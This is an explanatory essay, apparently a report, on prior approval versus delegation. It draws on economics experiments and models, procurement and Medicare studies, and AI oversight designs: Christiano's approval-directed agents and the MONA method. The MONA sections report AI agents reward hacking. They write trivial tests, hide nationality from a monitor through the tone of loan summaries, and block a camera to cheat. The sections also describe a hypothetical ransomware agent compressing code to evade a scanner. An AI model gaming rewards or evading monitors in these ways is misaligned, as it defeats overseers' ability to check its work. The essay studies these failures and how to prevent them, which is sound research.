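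These experiments measured what principals would give up to keep a right they already had, and an agent who has never had the final say may not miss it as much. But they suggest that the formula for effort leaves out part of his loss. In that formula, the buyer minds the officer's choice only because he gets *βb* instead of *b*. If he also values deciding for himself, he loses something under an approval rule even when she would choose the same laptop, and the school may have to pay him more to accept the job.

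### When a minimum signals distrust

An approver can also discourage an agent by seeming to distrust him. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave each agent 120 points and let him transfer any number of them to a principal, who received double. A selfish agent would transfer nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the decision to him or impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

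With a minimum of 5, agents transferred 12.2 points on average if the principal imposed it and 25.1 if she did not. The minimum prevented agents from giving nothing, but the principal lost more from their reduced generosity than she gained. The averages were 17.5 and 23.0 with a minimum of 10, and 25.4 and 26.7 with a minimum of 20, so the highest minimum made up for nearly all of the lost generosity.

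Agents were reacting partly to the principal's decision to impose a limit, and not only to the limit itself. When the experimenters, rather than the principal, set a minimum of 10, agents transferred considerably more than when she had imposed the same minimum. In the card game, by contrast, it didn't matter whether a principal or a computer had denied the agent control. A powerless agent's effort in that game might be wasted, whereas every point transferred in the transfer game reached the principal, so an agent who gave less was withholding a favour.

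Later experiments found weaker effects. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 subjects in all. Many agents again gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, but usually too little less to significantly reduce the total. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2011) found that agents reacted less badly when the minimum was not aimed only at them or when it protected something the principal already owned.

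Both of those conditions often hold for a finance officer, who protects the authority's money under a rule that covers every buyer. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that an ordinary signature rule will make people resentful enough to work less. A new rule for one buyer, introduced by an officer who could have left him alone, is more likely to do so. A minimum transfer is only roughly comparable to prior approval, though, because the agent knows exactly what it permits and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

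### An officer who rarely overrules

In the card game, a principal who had control and knew the cards overruled the agent whenever she wanted a different card. Few finance officers do this. If an officer replaces the buyer's choice with her own in only 5% of purchases, we can set *E* to 0.05, which gives a buyer's effort of 0.76 under approval and 0.78 under delegation, a difference too small to notice in the buyer's work.

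On this account, the power to overrule reduces an agent's effort only as far as he expects someone to use it. Carter and Kramer similarly measure lost freedom by the probability of interference. The buyer may still depend on the officer in Pettit's sense, but that won't harm his research into laptops much.

The agents who refused to search at all are a reason for caution, because they gave up money they could easily have earned even though they thought the principal had a fair chance of not seeing the cards. Some people might react the same way to an officer who overrules them once a year, but none of these experiments tested that.

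An officer who wants the buyer to keep investigating has to give him reason to expect that his research will affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. This is hard because the officer will sometimes know of a slightly better laptop and have to sign the buyer's order anyway.

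## What happens when an agent is built to do only what its approver would approve?

The buyer chooses a laptop first and then learns whether the finance officer agrees. The designer of an AI agent can combine choice and approval by building the agent to choose whatever its approver would rate most highly. Nobody then has to answer a request, because the agent has already considered the likely answer.

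### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this design in 2014. In the essay published as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action *a* with the highest value of:

E[Hugh's rating of *a* after long consideration]

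Here E stands for the expected value, the average over everything Hugh might say, weighted by how likely he is to say it.

Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to further its goal. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best. If Hugh would underrate a brilliant sacrifice, Arthur won't make it. Christiano concludes that "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability" limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

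Hugh has reasons to accept this limit. He doesn't rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents without spending time on them. The imagined Hugh can also use assistants and powerful computers, and spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second. He could rate small parts of Arthur's reasoning, such as which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. Christiano thinks that billions of these small judgements could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

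How well the design works depends on how Hugh would rate actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh would give 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that the ratings should reflect how bad each mistake would be. If Hugh would give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour and −100 to a crossing in which the bridge collapses, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

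Approval-directed agents avoid the delay of asking permission, but nobody independently checks their actions beforehand. The finance officer can stop an order that the buyer was sure she would sign, whereas if Arthur wrongly predicts that Hugh would approve, the action goes ahead. Christiano therefore suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer. Otherwise Arthur would not ask when it is confident but wrong.

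Christiano expected most mistakes in such a design to be mild. If Hugh were too apathetic to rate actions carefully, Arthur would do careless work, but it would not pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's wishes. He was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without internal goals, since Arthur might aim to predict Hugh well. He answered that Arthur could choose its internal steps by Hugh's approval too. As with asking permission to ask permission, this has to stop somewhere, so Arthur must take its simplest steps without considering Hugh's approval.

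### Approval as a training signal

Christiano's essay leaves open how to build Arthur. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) developed a related idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which changes how an agent learns from rewards.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high ones. The ordinary form of this training credits an action at step *t* with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. It favours the action with the highest expected value of:

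*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, up to the last step

The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops every later reward and favours the action with the highest value of:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

*A*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. She must make it without seeing what happens next, so the optimisation is short-sighted (myopic) and any foresight comes from her.

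The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, and an early step may earn little by itself but make cheating possible later. Suppose an AI buyer writes the test that new laptops must pass and then chooses the laptops. The overseer gives it a reward of 0.9 for a thorough test and 0.8 for a slack one. The buyer then earns 0.6 for the laptops if the test was thorough and 1 if it was slack, because any laptop passes a slack test.

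With *γ* = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the slack test with 1.8 and the thorough one with 1.5, so the agent learns to write slack tests. MONA credits them with only 0.8 and 0.9, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. It would still earn 1 for laptops that passed a slack test, but MONA would credit that reward to the choice of laptops, not to the test.

### Three places to cheat

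Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments. Two of the environments had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. Both methods received exactly the same rewards in these two environments.

In the first environment, the agent turns a programming problem into ten tests and then writes code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning usually wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function.

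Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward on the agent's own tests, but MONA did better on good tests that the researchers held back. The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often a normal coding agent would cheat.

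In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the researchers' invented data, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always right, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

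MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored much higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because they had learned to signal nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Her finances were described as sound in the summary when she was Welsh, but the summary included a warning about her very little disposable income when she was English. Changing the nationality on each application greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not change the MONA agents' scores.

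The monitor doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, but the agent still hid it. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before they trained it.

The third environment is a grid of 16 squares where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a box goes in. Each box earns a point, so an agent can cheat for an extra point by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the original researchers' released data and found that ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while MONA agents cheated 0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also found that MONA could retrain an agent that always cheated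 at first.

The researchers designed these environments so that cheating would be rewarded, but their attempt to build another one failed. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to take turns winning auctions at very low prices. Instead, the agents bid up to their limits under both that method and MONA, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### Where the approval comes from

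The overseer in the box game had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers calculated her approval from a perfect solution to the task. Heath replaced this overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. The agent also failed at nearly everything, which gave it few chances to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would produce a safe and useful agent after longer training, or one that starts cheating again.

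An overseer might try to improve her approval by checking how each step turns out, but this can bring the cheating back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model decide from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy favoured Welsh applicants without detecting that it was doing so.

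The researchers rank ways of forming approval by how much each relies on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the task by her own plan. This rules out any plan she could not carry out herself, so they usually prefer her to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. At the other end, she watches the whole task and rewards each step for the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

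A prediction market falls in between. Its traders might notice the hidden signals in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

### Plans the overseer can't follow

The main argument for MONA is that it can discourage a bad plan the overseer would never have recognised. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. When a scanner catches the malicious code, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for compressing the code until the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless that looks useful to the overseer, even if she had never thought about compression before.

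The same feature prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer can't follow. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move looked like a blunder to experts, who later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The consortium fee looks like a waste until the laptop order follows, but it is an easier case because the overseer is supposed to look ahead and the agent can explain what the fee is for.

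An agent can still do better than its overseer. People can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised, and an agent may carry out a plan faster or on a larger scale than they could. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the total reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can copy the expert or choose something she would rate higher. But this guarantee applies only to the stated reward, so it doesn't help if that reward is wrong.

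Designers can also let the agent learn from a few later rewards before the overseer's estimate takes over. In the box game, lengthening this horizon made the agent better at the task but eventually brought back the cheating, so the best horizon depends on how much a designer trusts the reward. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems than those of early 2025. They advised against using it on the agents of that time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those agents' cheating.

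### Learning to please

Training an agent to win approval gives it a reason to please the approver, just as the buyer has a reason to flatter the finance officer. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding environment, agents sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers had to discourage this by penalising long programs.

In *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that cheating in one step is easier to notice and usually does less harm than cheating over several steps. A reader objected that the agent might learn to produce steps that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An overseer who carelessly approved a click on the menu would next approve going back, so the agent would waste a few clicks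 and still book the table. This is a good answer for careless overseers and weak agents, but it barely addresses agents skilled at persuasion.

Filan (2025), interviewing Lindner for a podcast, raised a harder objection, which he credited to the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI agent is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because she imagines the finished book selling well, not realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The agent then earns approval for the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though its training ignored every later reward.

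Lindner argued earlier in the interview that a step that prepares for cheating must look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that such steps usually look odd. This is plausible if the agent finds them by chance, but less so if it can make them look normal. The blog post concedes that every step towards a disastrous hack might look best to people.

Filan also questioned what the coding experiment had proved, because a rater that judged only correctness would give full marks to a trivial but correct test. In the laptop example, the slack test would then also score 0.9, and MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer the thorough one. Lindner said that the rater probably favoured thorough tests a little despite its instructions, as he thought a person would, and that the team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least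 slightly prefers the honest step, although she need not know how the other step would lead to cheating.

### Does such an agent have discretion?

Arthur has a lot of operational autonomy because it never has to wait for an answer. It also has discretion in Dworkin's first sense, since nobody could apply Hugh's standards mechanically. But unlike the buyer, who judges which laptop suits the school, Arthur judges which one Hugh would say suits it.

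How much this matters depends on what the imagined Hugh knows. Suppose Arthur has read 500 repair reports. If it predicts what Hugh would say after reading them too, the reports can change which laptops the school gets, much as the buyer's research does. Otherwise they make no difference. In both cases, Hugh's values determine how much an extra year of battery life is worth. Arthur has strong discretion only among options it expects Hugh to rate equally, such as the 12 suitable purchases if he would be happy with any of them.

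An agent trained with MONA does not have to predict anyone's opinion when it acts. It may be more like a buyer who, after years under one officer, chooses as she taught him without wondering what she would say. The agent also learns from the results of its own decisions, not only from the overseer. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA agent's summaries to a copy of the model that had not had this training, and the copy earned only about half as much reward for its decisions.

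MONA lets an agent work out for itself how to do well within a step, but rewards a plan that spans several steps only as far as the overseer can see the point of each one. The agent's discretion depends on the size of a step. If buying the laptops is a single step, the agent can choose how to buy them, as under outcome-level delegation. If each email is a step, every email has to make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, so an overseer who knows the laptop market well can give the agent more discretion.

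## When does prior approval improve results, and when does it worsen them?

An overseer who knows the market that well also needs the agent's knowledge less. Economists have modelled the opposite case, in which only the agent knows the right decision but he prefers a slightly different one. They can use the model to calculate what a principal loses if she decides alone, takes the agent's advice, hands over the decision, or hands it over with a limit.

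### An agent who knows more and wants more

Suppose the right price for a school laptop depends on how roughly the pupils will treat it. A £350 machine is good enough if it will stay on a desk, but the school should pay £450 if pupils will carry it home every day. The buyer has talked to the teachers and knows the right price. The authority knows only that it lies between £350 and £450, and considers every price in that range equally likely. The buyer likes good machines, so he always wants to spend a little more than he should.

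In the model, the right decision is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for £350 and 1 for £450. Only the agent sees *θ*, and he wants *θ* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. A bias of 0.1 means he would spend £10 too much on each laptop, and a bias of 0.3 means £30. If the final decision is *p*, the principal loses (*p* − *θ*)², so an error of £20 is four times as bad as one of £10. The agent loses (*p* − *θ* − *b*)². The principal cannot pay him to choose differently.

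If the principal decides alone, she should choose the middle of the range, 0.5 (£400). Her expected loss is the variance of *θ*, which is 1/12 (about 0.0833), whatever the agent's bias.

She could instead ask the agent what *θ* is and then decide. If she believed every report, he would add *b* to each one, so she can't take exact figures at face value. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that he can still tell her something. With a bias of 0.1, he can say "low" when *θ* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary he wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between her two responses, so he gains nothing by lying. In general, he can send *N* different messages if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and with *N* messages her expected loss is:

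1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

If the officer may replace the buyer's proposal with any choice of her own, his proposal is only advice. For a bias of 0.1, the largest possible *N* is 2 and the loss is 0.0208 + 0.0100 = 0.0308. For a bias of 0.3, *N* is 1, so she can't believe anything he says and might as well decide alone.

Full delegation is simpler. The agent chooses *θ* + *b*, the decision is always wrong by *b*, and the principal loses *b*².

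Finally, she can let him choose anything up to a ceiling *c*. He chooses *θ* + *b* if that is allowed and *c* otherwise, so the ceiling binds whenever *θ* is above *c* − *b*. The best ceiling is the midpoint of the values of *θ* for which it binds, just as £400 was the best choice for the whole range. So *c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling is £440, and it binds when the right price is above £430.

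The principal loses *b*² when *θ* is below 1 − 2*b*. In the remaining range, which has a width of 2*b*, the decision sits in the middle and she loses *b*²/3 on average. Her expected loss is therefore:

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

The formula holds for biases up to 0.5, where the ceiling leaves her no better off than deciding alone. The table gives the loss for each buyer and its square root in pounds, which is a rough guide to the typical error per laptop.

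| Arrangement | Loss if *b* = 0.1 | Loss if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 0.0833 (£29) | 0.0833 (£29) |
| Agent reports, principal decides | 0.0308 (£18) | 0.0833 (£29) |
| Full delegation | 0.0100 (£10) | 0.0900 (£30) |
| Delegation capped at 1 − *b* | 0.0087 (£9) | 0.0540 (£23) |

With the less biased buyer, nearly all the benefit comes from letting him decide. Full delegation removes 88% of the loss the authority would suffer by deciding alone, and the ceiling removes only 13% of what is left. With the more biased buyer, full delegation is slightly worse than guessing £400 every time, but a ceiling of £420 cuts the loss from full delegation by 40%. Bengt Holmström studied delegation within such limits in 1984. He worked out the authority's best limits for cases like this one, as Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano did later.

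Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate fully to a better-informed agent than to rely on the agent's advice, unless their aims differ a lot relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the laptop example, full delegation is better whenever the bias *b* is below about 0.29 (*b*² < 1/12).

The model can also include agents' honest mistakes. Let *v* be the average squared error in the agent's estimate of *θ*, and *w* the average squared error in the principal's. The principal's average loss is then *b*² + *v* if she delegates and *w* if she decides alone. If a new buyer has a bias of 0.1 and a *v* of 0.08, the authority loses 0.09 by delegating to him, which is more than it would lose by guessing. It would still lose 0.01 by delegating to a perfectly informed buyer with the same bias, and a finance officer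 who has just bought laptops for twenty other schools might know enough to keep the loss below that.

### Why an ordinary veto can backfire

The ceiling in the last row of the table is set in advance, so nobody has to approve each proposal. If the finance officer has a veto instead, she must judge every proposal herself. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the approver knows what a proposal is worth to her, but the finance officer has to infer this from what the buyer asks for.

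Suppose a buyer always asks for £10 more per laptop than the right price, and the approver knows this. If she refuses his request, an old contract supplies laptops at £400. When he asks for £405, she can work out that the right price is £395. She refuses, because £400 is closer to that than £405 is. By the same reasoning, she would refuse every request between £400 and £420.

A buyer who expects refusals will ask for £421 when he wants £418, because the principal would sign for £421 if she took the request at face value. A buyer who wants only £415 will also ask for £421. Once she realises this, she can no longer infer the right price from a request for £421. Each refusal was sensible given what she knew, but the buyer's expectation of refusals makes his requests less informative. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict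 between her and the agent is extreme.

How large the bias must be before a veto can help depends on the default. The working paper *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's result for uniform *θ*. With a default of *p*₀, full delegation beats the veto whenever the bias *b* is no more than (1 − *p*₀)/3. Above that, the veto is at least as good, provided the principal isn't too risk-averse. With a default of £400 the threshold is about 0.17, so full delegation is better with the less biased buyer, and the veto may help with the more biased one.

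A principal who can choose the default can do much better. *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov, 2008) proved that a veto with the right default can achieve the best outcome available to her. For the less biased buyer, the right default is 0.9, so a refusal would get the school £440 laptops. When he asks for £390, the officer infers that £380 is right and signs, because £390 is much closer to £380 than £440 is. She signs every other request below £440 for the same reason. If he asks for £445, she refuses and he gets £440. The school ends up with exactly the laptops it would have had under a £440 ceiling, and the authority's expected loss is again 0.0087.

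This default looks strange because refusing an overspending buyer's proposal gives him one of the most expensive laptops he could have hoped for. In Oregon's school votes, a tolerable fallback protected voters from officials who threatened them with closed schools. By contrast, an officer who doesn't know the right price is too ready to refuse, and an unattractive default keeps her from refusing proposals that are only slightly too expensive. The smaller the buyer's bias, the more extreme the default has to be.

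The officer must also give up nearly every other power over the order. If she could change a request for £425 to £415, she would, to correct his bias. He would expect this and exaggerate, and his proposals would become only advice again. Mylovanov shows that, to get the best outcome, the principal can keep the option of choosing at most one of the decisions the agent would normally make, and it must be the most extreme one.

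The result also requires that the agent not want to spend too much when pupils need little and too little when they need a lot, as a buyer who drifts towards mid-priced machines would. With such a buyer, no default lets a veto reproduce every possible set of limits, although it might still reproduce the best one. A veto also can't reproduce arrangements that settle the matter by lottery. The same rules can produce several stable patterns of behaviour, so the officer and the buyer must both expect the good one. Mylovanov's result shows what a veto can achieve under favourable conditions, but most organisations haven't chosen their default with these conditions in mind.

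Other models favour the veto more. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino (2007) considers agents who would carry out poor projects if nobody could stop them. If the prospect of a veto leads them to drop these projects, and such projects are common enough, the veto beats delegation however far apart the principal's and agent's aims are. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei consider an agent who wants the same thing whatever the facts, like a salesman on commission who wants every customer to sign. They show that a veto can be the best arrangement if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo.

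Sometimes the approver has the private knowledge, as when the buyer doesn't know which prices the officer would accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find that the proposer then usually does better to offer a menu than a single proposal, and that this can leave both sides better off. In their model, unlike Holmström's, the proposer should often allow more choice when the two sides' aims are likely to be further apart. A buyer who sends the officer three quotes and lets her pick may therefore get more of what he wants than one who sends only his favourite.

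### When the approver causes the trouble

The approver in these models wants what the authority wants and answers at once. Real approvers are often employees with their own habits and interests, and they can be slow. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when such approvers lose some of their power. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and a sample of 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who buy supplies for public offices. A monitor normally has to approve each purchase before the government pays for it.

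The researchers shifted some authority from the monitors to one group of officers, who also received cash they could spend without prior approval. A second group could earn a bonus for buying well, a third got both the authority and the bonus, and a comparison group got neither. Officers who received only the extra authority paid 9% less, with no loss of quality. On the school's £96,000 order, 9% would be £8,640. An approval system that added this much to every such order would have to prevent the loss of the full £96,000 about once in every eleven orders to break even.

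Prices fell more where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. A supplier who expects to wait months for his money will probably charge for the wait, so an officer who can pay promptly has something to bargain with. The bonus alone did little unless the monitor was prompt, perhaps because an officer under a slow monitor can't get a much better price however hard he tries.

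The experiment is strong evidence against these monitors, but the saving would probably be smaller where approval takes only a day. It also measured only the behaviour of officers already in the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, warns that jobs with more freedom may attract dishonest officers, although reducing the monitors' power might also attract better applicants to be monitors. It concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends rigorous audits after the purchase instead.

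To see how much delay a check can justify, suppose an officer discovers the right price in a share *q* of cases and corrects the order, and signs the rest as they stand. The expected loss falls from *b*² to (1 − *q*)*b*², so she saves *qb*². If asking and waiting cost *d*, on the same scale, approval is worth having only if:

*qb*² > *d*

An officer who finds the right price half the time saves 0.005 when the buyer's bias is 0.1 and nine times as much, 0.045, when it is 0.3. If each request costs 0.01, requiring approval is worthwhile only for the more biased buyer. The calculation leaves out the possibility that buyers may put in less effort when they could be overruled.

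### When the agent has favourites

The Punjab officers seem to have used their freedom mostly to get better prices. Hungarian officials did worse after a 2011 law gave them more choice over whom to buy from. Before then, they had to award most contracts by open auction, but the law let them invite as few as three firms to compete for contracts they expected to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that this freedom raised prices, led officials to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with ties to the governing party.

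An earlier draft, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017), covers about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014. Before the reform, officials used procedures that let them choose the competitors for about 3.5% of contracts. Afterwards, they used them for more than half. After the reform, contracts also clustered just under 25 million forints in expected value, which they hadn't done before. To avoid an auction, officials seem to have bought less than they otherwise would have. They mostly had not split big contracts into small ones.

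This clustering makes the raw comparison misleading. Just below the line, officials who invited firms paid about 9% more than officials who held auctions, and the firms they chose were about 32% less productive. But corrupt or incompetent officials may have been keener to get below the line, and they might have bought badly in an auction too. Szucs used the years before the reform to estimate who had moved below the line and corrected for it. After this correction, he estimates that discretion raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered contractors' productivity by 10% to 12%.

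To test for favouritism, researchers checked whether the 500 biggest winners of public contracts had political connections, such as an owner or manager who had stood for election. The cluster below the line was larger when a connected firm took part. Szucs estimated that in those cases officials would give up an extra 25 percentage points of a contract's value to avoid an auction. Auctions are slow, so officials might have had honest reasons to avoid them, but that wouldn't explain why they gave up so much more when a connected firm was bidding.

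The Hungarian officials had a large bias, *b* in the model. But an open auction differs from prior approval because nobody has to agree to the winner as long as the official follows the procedure. The study therefore shows the harm an agent's bias can do, but it offers little evidence on whether requiring a finance officer's signature would have prevented that harm. If the finance officer belonged to the same party, the requirement might not have prevented any of it.

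The draft's simulations also suggest that some discretion can improve results. With a threshold of about 6 million forints, around $21,000, officials who wanted to favour a firm would have had to shrink their contracts a lot to get under it. Bad purchases would therefore have been smaller, and Szucs estimated that this effect outweighs the harm from discretion when the threshold is low. A school authority that requires an officer's signature on every order above £10,000 should likewise expect some orders for £9,900, and the number of these would be a rough indication of how much buyers want to avoid the officer.

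Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is mixed. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) studied changes to similar thresholds for Czech construction contracts in 2012 and 2016. Prices fell when the government narrowed officials' discretion and did not change when the government widened it. However, there was no saving on contracts with politically connected firms, where a rule against favouritism is most needed. *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes in Europe* (Hoekman and Tas, 2024) compared 33 countries and found that tighter restrictions were associated with higher prices. This comparison is weaker evidence than a study of a reform in one country, because governments may restrict officials most where purchases were already expensive.

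### When asking is meant to take effort

The Punjab and Hungarian studies measure success mainly by price, but in medicine a refusal that saves money may also leave a patient untreated. American health insurers often require prior authorisation for expensive drugs. The doctor must fill in a form explaining why the patient needs the drug, and the insurer pays only if it agrees. The answer usually takes one to five working days. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studies this rule in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

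The researchers looked at people with low incomes, who pay almost nothing for covered drugs. Medicare randomly assigns many of them to one of several private drug plans, and 91% stayed in their assigned plan. Since one plan may require authorisation for a drug that another covers without it, the researchers could compare similar people in the same region and year who differed only in whether their doctor had to request authorisation.

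Requiring authorisation cut the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken it got a related drug, and slightly more than half got neither. Across all drugs, the restrictions saved about $96 per person per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork. The researchers couldn't observe the paperwork, so they based the $10 on earlier estimates of what a request costs and how often insurers refuse one. Even if the true figure were five times as high, the insurers' savings would exceed it.

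The rule can save money in two ways. The form gives the insurer facts about the patient, such as which drugs have already failed. Filling it in also takes effort, and a doctor who doubts the drug will help may not bother. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agent can't convey much because he can exaggerate without effort or penalty. A tedious form makes exaggeration less attractive, so the insurer learns something from the doctor's willingness to fill it in.

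Doctors also have to fill in the authorisation form for patients who clearly need the drug. Suppose 100 patients are prescribed a drug that costs $1,000 each, and each form costs $40 to complete and process. If authorisation deters 27 of them, it saves $27,000, and the other 73 forms cost $2,920. For a $10 drug, it would save $270 and those forms would still cost $2,920. Insurers seem to understand this, since the 4% or so of prescriptions they restricted made up 20% of net drug spending in 2015. Brot and colleagues estimate that if insurers had restricted every drug, the extra paperwork would have cost more than it saved.

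It is much less clear whether the savings were worth what patients lost. To estimate how much patients valued the drugs they went without, the researchers looked at how similar people's drug use changed when they joined the subsidy and no longer had to pay. If the rule deterred only the patients who valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 per person per year. If it deterred patients at random, the loss was about $207. Subtracting this loss and the paperwork costs from the $96 gives a gain of about $30 in the first case and a loss of about $121 in the second. These estimates are crude, partly because a drug's price includes the manufacturer's profit, which is a cost to Medicare but not to society. What people will pay for a drug may also not be a good measure of how much they need it, especially if they are poor.

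The researchers could not determine the effect on health. Authorisation rules vary by drug, but health is measured for the whole patient, so they had to measure how many of each patient's existing drugs a plan restricted. The results were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a considerable benefit. An earlier version, *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023), suggested that the savings exceeded the value of the forgone drugs to patients, but by 2024 the team said this was unclear. The later position seems right, because if even a small share of the untreated patients became seriously ill, the cost could far exceed $96.

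### Can anyone undo the mistake?

The model's squared loss is the same for all errors of the same size, whether or not someone can correct them later. One can account for whether errors are correctable by comparing the harm a check prevents with the harm it causes.

Let *h* be the share of requests that would do harm, *H* the harm each would do, and *c* the chance that the approver catches it. Let *r* be the share of the harm that someone could repair afterwards. On the other side, each request costs *d* in time and delay, and the approver wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good requests, at a cost of *G* each. Prior approval is worth having if:

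*hcH*(1 − *r*) > *d* + (1 − *h*)*fG*

If one in 100 orders like the £96,000 laptop order went to a fraudster and the officer caught half of these frauds, her check would save an average of £480 per order, assuming the authority could never recover the money. If asking for approval cost £100 and she wrongly refused 2% of good orders, at a cost of £4,000 each, the check would cost about £179 per order and be worth having. If the bank could recover 90% of a fraudulent payment, the check would save only £48, less than it cost. The authority would break even if about 63% could be recovered.

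The officer's value depends partly on how much her check deters, as in Marino's model. If three orders in 100 would be fraudulent without her, and she deters two of the three buyers from submitting theirs, she saves another £1,920 per order, four times what she saves by catching fraud. A strict audit after the purchase might deter some of the same buyers without delaying anyone, though probably not those who plan to disappear with the money.

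The harm from a wrong refusal, *G*, also varies. If the officer turns down good laptops, the buyer can usually find others a week later, so *G* is small. A patient whose condition worsens while an insurer considers a form may never recover, even if the insurer approves the drug on appeal. If the insurer pays too quickly, it may be able to reclaim the money from the pharmacy. For an urgent drug, it would make more sense to let the doctor prescribe at once and have the insurer examine the claim afterwards.

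## Can a person give every action a real check?

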